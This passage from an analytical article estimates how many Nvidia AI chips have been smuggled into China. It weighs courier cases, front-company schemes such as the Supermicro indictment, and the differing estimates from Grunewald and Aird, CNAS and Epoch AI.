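A desktop CPU weighs about 29 grams, according to the measurement Temsamani used for the Qingmao case. Nvidia sells some of its AI chips on cards that plug into an ordinary computer. An A100 card weighs about 1.2 kilograms, so six weigh just over seven kilograms, less than the 8.9 kilograms of CPUs that the Qingmao traveler was wearing. But the cards are about 27 centimeters long and several centimeters thick, so they fit much better in a suitcase than under a shirt. An Nvidia server with eight H100s weighs 123 kilograms, according to *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

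In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that a student had carried six A100s into China in luggage. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research organization Epoch AI, includes this case and counts the six chips as equal to 1.9 H100s. One of the study's tables calls them H100s, but the conversion only makes sense for A100s, which are about a third as powerful. Nvidia's "tall tales" objection therefore does not hold for single cards.

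Other couriers may have done the same undetected. Epoch AI also lists a merchant in Shenzhen who handled 60 A100s, and the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising banned chips online, many with a few dozen in stock. Nobody knows how much of that stock came from small smugglers and how much from big shipments that dealers split up.

### Front companies and freight

Nvidia and the server makers can sell AI chips to many countries without an American license, and the big schemes exploit this. A company in one of those countries orders the chips, claims that it or a local customer will use them, and sends them to China.

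In 2023, before most of the known cases came to light, Grunewald and Aird described two ways smugglers could obtain AI chips for China. In one, many shell companies each buy a small number of chips from distributors. In the other, a few real cloud-computing companies buy thousands directly from Nvidia or a server maker and pass most of them on. They expected smugglers to use commercial shipping, which is cheaper and more reliable than avoiding customs altogether. An export enforcement expert told them that air cargo was the most likely choice. By their figures, one large cargo plane could carry about 550 eight-chip servers, or 4,400 chips.

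Later reporting supports much of this. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), summarizes journalists' interviews with Chinese chip sellers. Most of the sellers said they worked with several distributors, used shell companies abroad and relabeled shipments, for example as tea or toys.

#### Supermicro

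In March 2026, American prosecutors unsealed the largest case, an indictment of three people associated with Supermicro. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, a Southeast Asian company ordered servers that Supermicro assembled in the United States, then forwarded them in unmarked boxes to the real buyers in China. The company became Supermicro's 11th-largest customer in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million in purchases, and its orders eventually reached $2.5 billion.

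Prosecutors say that Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, directed the scheme. In January 2025 he allegedly texted one of the buyer's executives, urging them to speed things up before 13 May. Fortune attributes the restrictions that worried him to the Trump administration, but the date fits the Biden administration's diffusion rule. If he meant that rule, the message supports Anthropic's warning that buyers were hurrying to beat the May deadline.

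The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the Southeast Asian company bought. Epoch AI points out that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, all from April and May 2025, although it also says most of the company's servers ended up there.

One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Supermicro is not a defendant, according to its own *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not prove Liaw's role or the full $2.5 billion.

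#### Taiwan

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 of the servers reached China and 56 never left Taiwan. Fifty of those that reached China went through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and eight went through Japan and then Hong Kong. Some of the defendants allegedly set up a company in Japan and created fake websites.

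B300 servers normally hold eight GPUs, so the 74 servers would have contained about 590, nearly a hundred times as many as the student carried. The defendants include two people from Supermicro and a senior manager at Nvidia. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) calls this the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports. ABC News reports no convictions.

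#### Malaysia

On 15 October 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 30 servers with AI chips in a shipment declared as electronic components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the servers were being shipped from one Asian country to another without the permit that Malaysia has required since 2025. The customs director would not name either country, so China is a reasonable but unconfirmed guess for the destination.

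Officials linked the shipment to a syndicate behind at least five cases, with seizures worth more than 100 million ringgit, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). Two of those cases alone account for that sum. The October servers were worth 49.5 million ringgit, and The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) puts the 72 servers that officers seized in June at 52.9 million.

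#### What courts have established

| Case | Goods | Reached China? | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | servers worth $2.5 billion | at least $510 million worth, allegedly | one guilty plea; Liaw denies the charges |
| Taiwan | 130 B300 servers | 74, according to prosecutors | nine people charged |
| Malaysia, October 2026 | 30 servers | no, seized on the way; destination undisclosed | under investigation |
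| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | yes, according to the plea deal | plea deal |

Very little of the alleged smuggling has led to a conviction. The alleged diversions in Epoch AI's table for 2024 and 2025 total about 157,000 chips. Supermicro accounts for about 80,000 and Nvidia's former customer Megaspeed for 50,000. A plea deal confirms Hao Global's 1,776 chips, which are about 1% of the total.

The Megaspeed number is particularly uncertain because it is the difference between two figures. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and a chip missing from an inventory is not necessarily in China.

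### Three estimates

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird, October 2023 | 2023 | hundreds of chips | 25 to 5,000 (95% interval) |
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | about 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million (90% interval) |

Grunewald and Aird describe their figure for 2023 as a guess. They based it partly on a Reuters report that vendors in China and Hong Kong could easily get small numbers of A100s, and on a video of someone who seemed to have four H100s. They also reasoned that Chinese companies had little need for smuggled chips because they could legally buy the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections to other chips. Later that month, the new American rule dropped the data-transfer condition, so those two chips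 also needed a license. This probably explains much of why later estimates are so much higher.

The same report forecast that 5,500 chips would be smuggled in 2025, with a range of 150 to 200,000, if people linked to the Chinese state tried to smuggle on a large scale and the United States took no new countermeasures. For example, it assumed that the cloud-company route would involve about two front companies, each buying 8,000 chips a year and sending 80% of them to China. The forecast now looks far too low, because Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips, above the top of the range.

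CNAS used a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain input, such as the number of front companies or the size of their orders, and repeats the calculation many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the answer is. CNAS modeled the same two routes as Grunewald and Aird, but by then it had reports of real deals, including a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. As a rough check, it searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The listings implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS warns that the data are patchy and probably unreliable.

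Epoch AI's estimate is in H100-equivalents, so an A100 counts as about a third of a chip and a newer B200 as more than two. It covers only chips that physically entered China, and leaves out those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Epoch AI built two models of the same quantity:

- **Diversion.** This model starts from the alleged cases, reduces them to allow for false claims and for chips that never arrived, and then scales the result up for cases that nobody has discovered. The median is about 530,000.
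- **Resale.** This one multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, with anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips each. It then adds chips that users smuggled in without going through a seller. The median is about 700,000.

Epoch AI combined the two, with more weight on the diversion model, to get 660,000. That would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

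Some of the same cases and press reports went into both models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were separate. The three studies are also not fully independent, because Grunewald worked on the first two and Epoch AI adapted much of its resale model from CNAS.

### The detection rate

The biggest weakness is that nobody knows what share of the smuggling has come to light. Epoch AI assumes a median of about 25%, with a 90% interval that it gives as 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note. It based the median partly on its estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), but chip smuggling may not resemble either crime.

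The estimate depends heavily on the assumed share. If all 157,000 chips in Epoch AI's table reached China and made up 80% of the total, the total would be about 196,000. If they made up 10%, it would be almost 1.6 million.

Epoch AI is "almost certain" that the real total of AI chips smuggled into China is higher than the roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents publicly alleged. This seems slightly overconfident, since Megaspeed's missing chips account for 111,000 of that figure and Epoch AI's own model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

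Even so, the figures would have to be very wrong for the total to be only in the hundreds. The Hao Global case alone involved 1,776 chips.

### Six chips at a time

The student's six A100s are about 1/26,000 of the chips in Epoch AI's table. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 is 466,000 actual chips. Moving that many six at a time would take about 78,000 trips, or 106 a day for two years. Epoch AI's full range implies between 48 and 248 trips a day.

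Hand-carrying would still be physically possible. Hundreds of thousands of people cross between the mainland and Hong Kong or Macau every day, and 106 couriers could easily go unnoticed among them. But couriers could not have carried much of what Epoch AI thinks was smuggled. It estimates that about half of the chips in 2025 were B200s or B300s, which Nvidia sells for servers and not on plug-in cards. Freight is also much less work, since the 74 servers in the Taiwan case replaced nearly a hundred trips.

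Border arrests can't be used to estimate how many AI chips reach China. The four main body-strapping cases involved 907 CPUs and no AI chips, so dividing the number of AI chips seized by the share of couriers caught would give zero, whatever that share is. The true number is higher, since the student got through with AI chips.

The method would not work well for CPUs either. No one has published a catch rate, so the 907 CPUs could represent about 9,000 if officers catch one courier in ten, or 907,000 if they catch one in a thousand. Customs also chooses which arrests to publicize, and a fake pregnancy is more newsworthy than a mislabeled box.

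Investigations of companies reveal more than arrests at the border. Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments, because investigators can examine orders, invoices and messages. Catching a courier with chips taped to his legs provides evidence of only one load. A few huge schemes account for most of the chips allegedly smuggled, so missing one would distort an estimate more than missing thousands of couriers.

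### Chips waiting in Hong Kong

Mainland customs had no particular reason to look for AI chips in 2022 and 2023, before China limited their import. In July 2025, the United States lifted its ban on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, and China then restricted imports of it. China now also limits imports of the much stronger H200.

By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for shipment to the mainland, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The United States allows Nvidia to sell H200s to approved Chinese customers and had approved ten companies by May, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But the Chinese government wants to limit dependence on American technology and has not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies have received about 10,000 H200s each. An H200 counts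 as one H100-equivalent, so the chips in Hong Kong have almost as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025.

Small quantities of H200s have already reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, and the reward for smuggling them is large. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times as much as a year earlier. The increase was roughly 500,000 yuan per chip, or about $70,000. By comparison, the courier with 239 Core i5s avoided about $27 of tax on each one.

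A traveler caught at the Shenzhen border with real AI chips would be less surprising now than in 2022, but the arrest would be harder to interpret. Someone with an H200 might be evading China's import limits, Chinese tax, American export controls or all three. If Nvidia had permission to sell the chip to a Chinese company, and it was on its way to that company, there might be no violation of American rules. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, would be much clearer evidence of a violation. The customs notice would need to include the model, and investigators would need to identify the buyer and the intended recipient.

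A rise in seizures could mean that more people were smuggling AI chips, or that Chinese customs had started looking for them.
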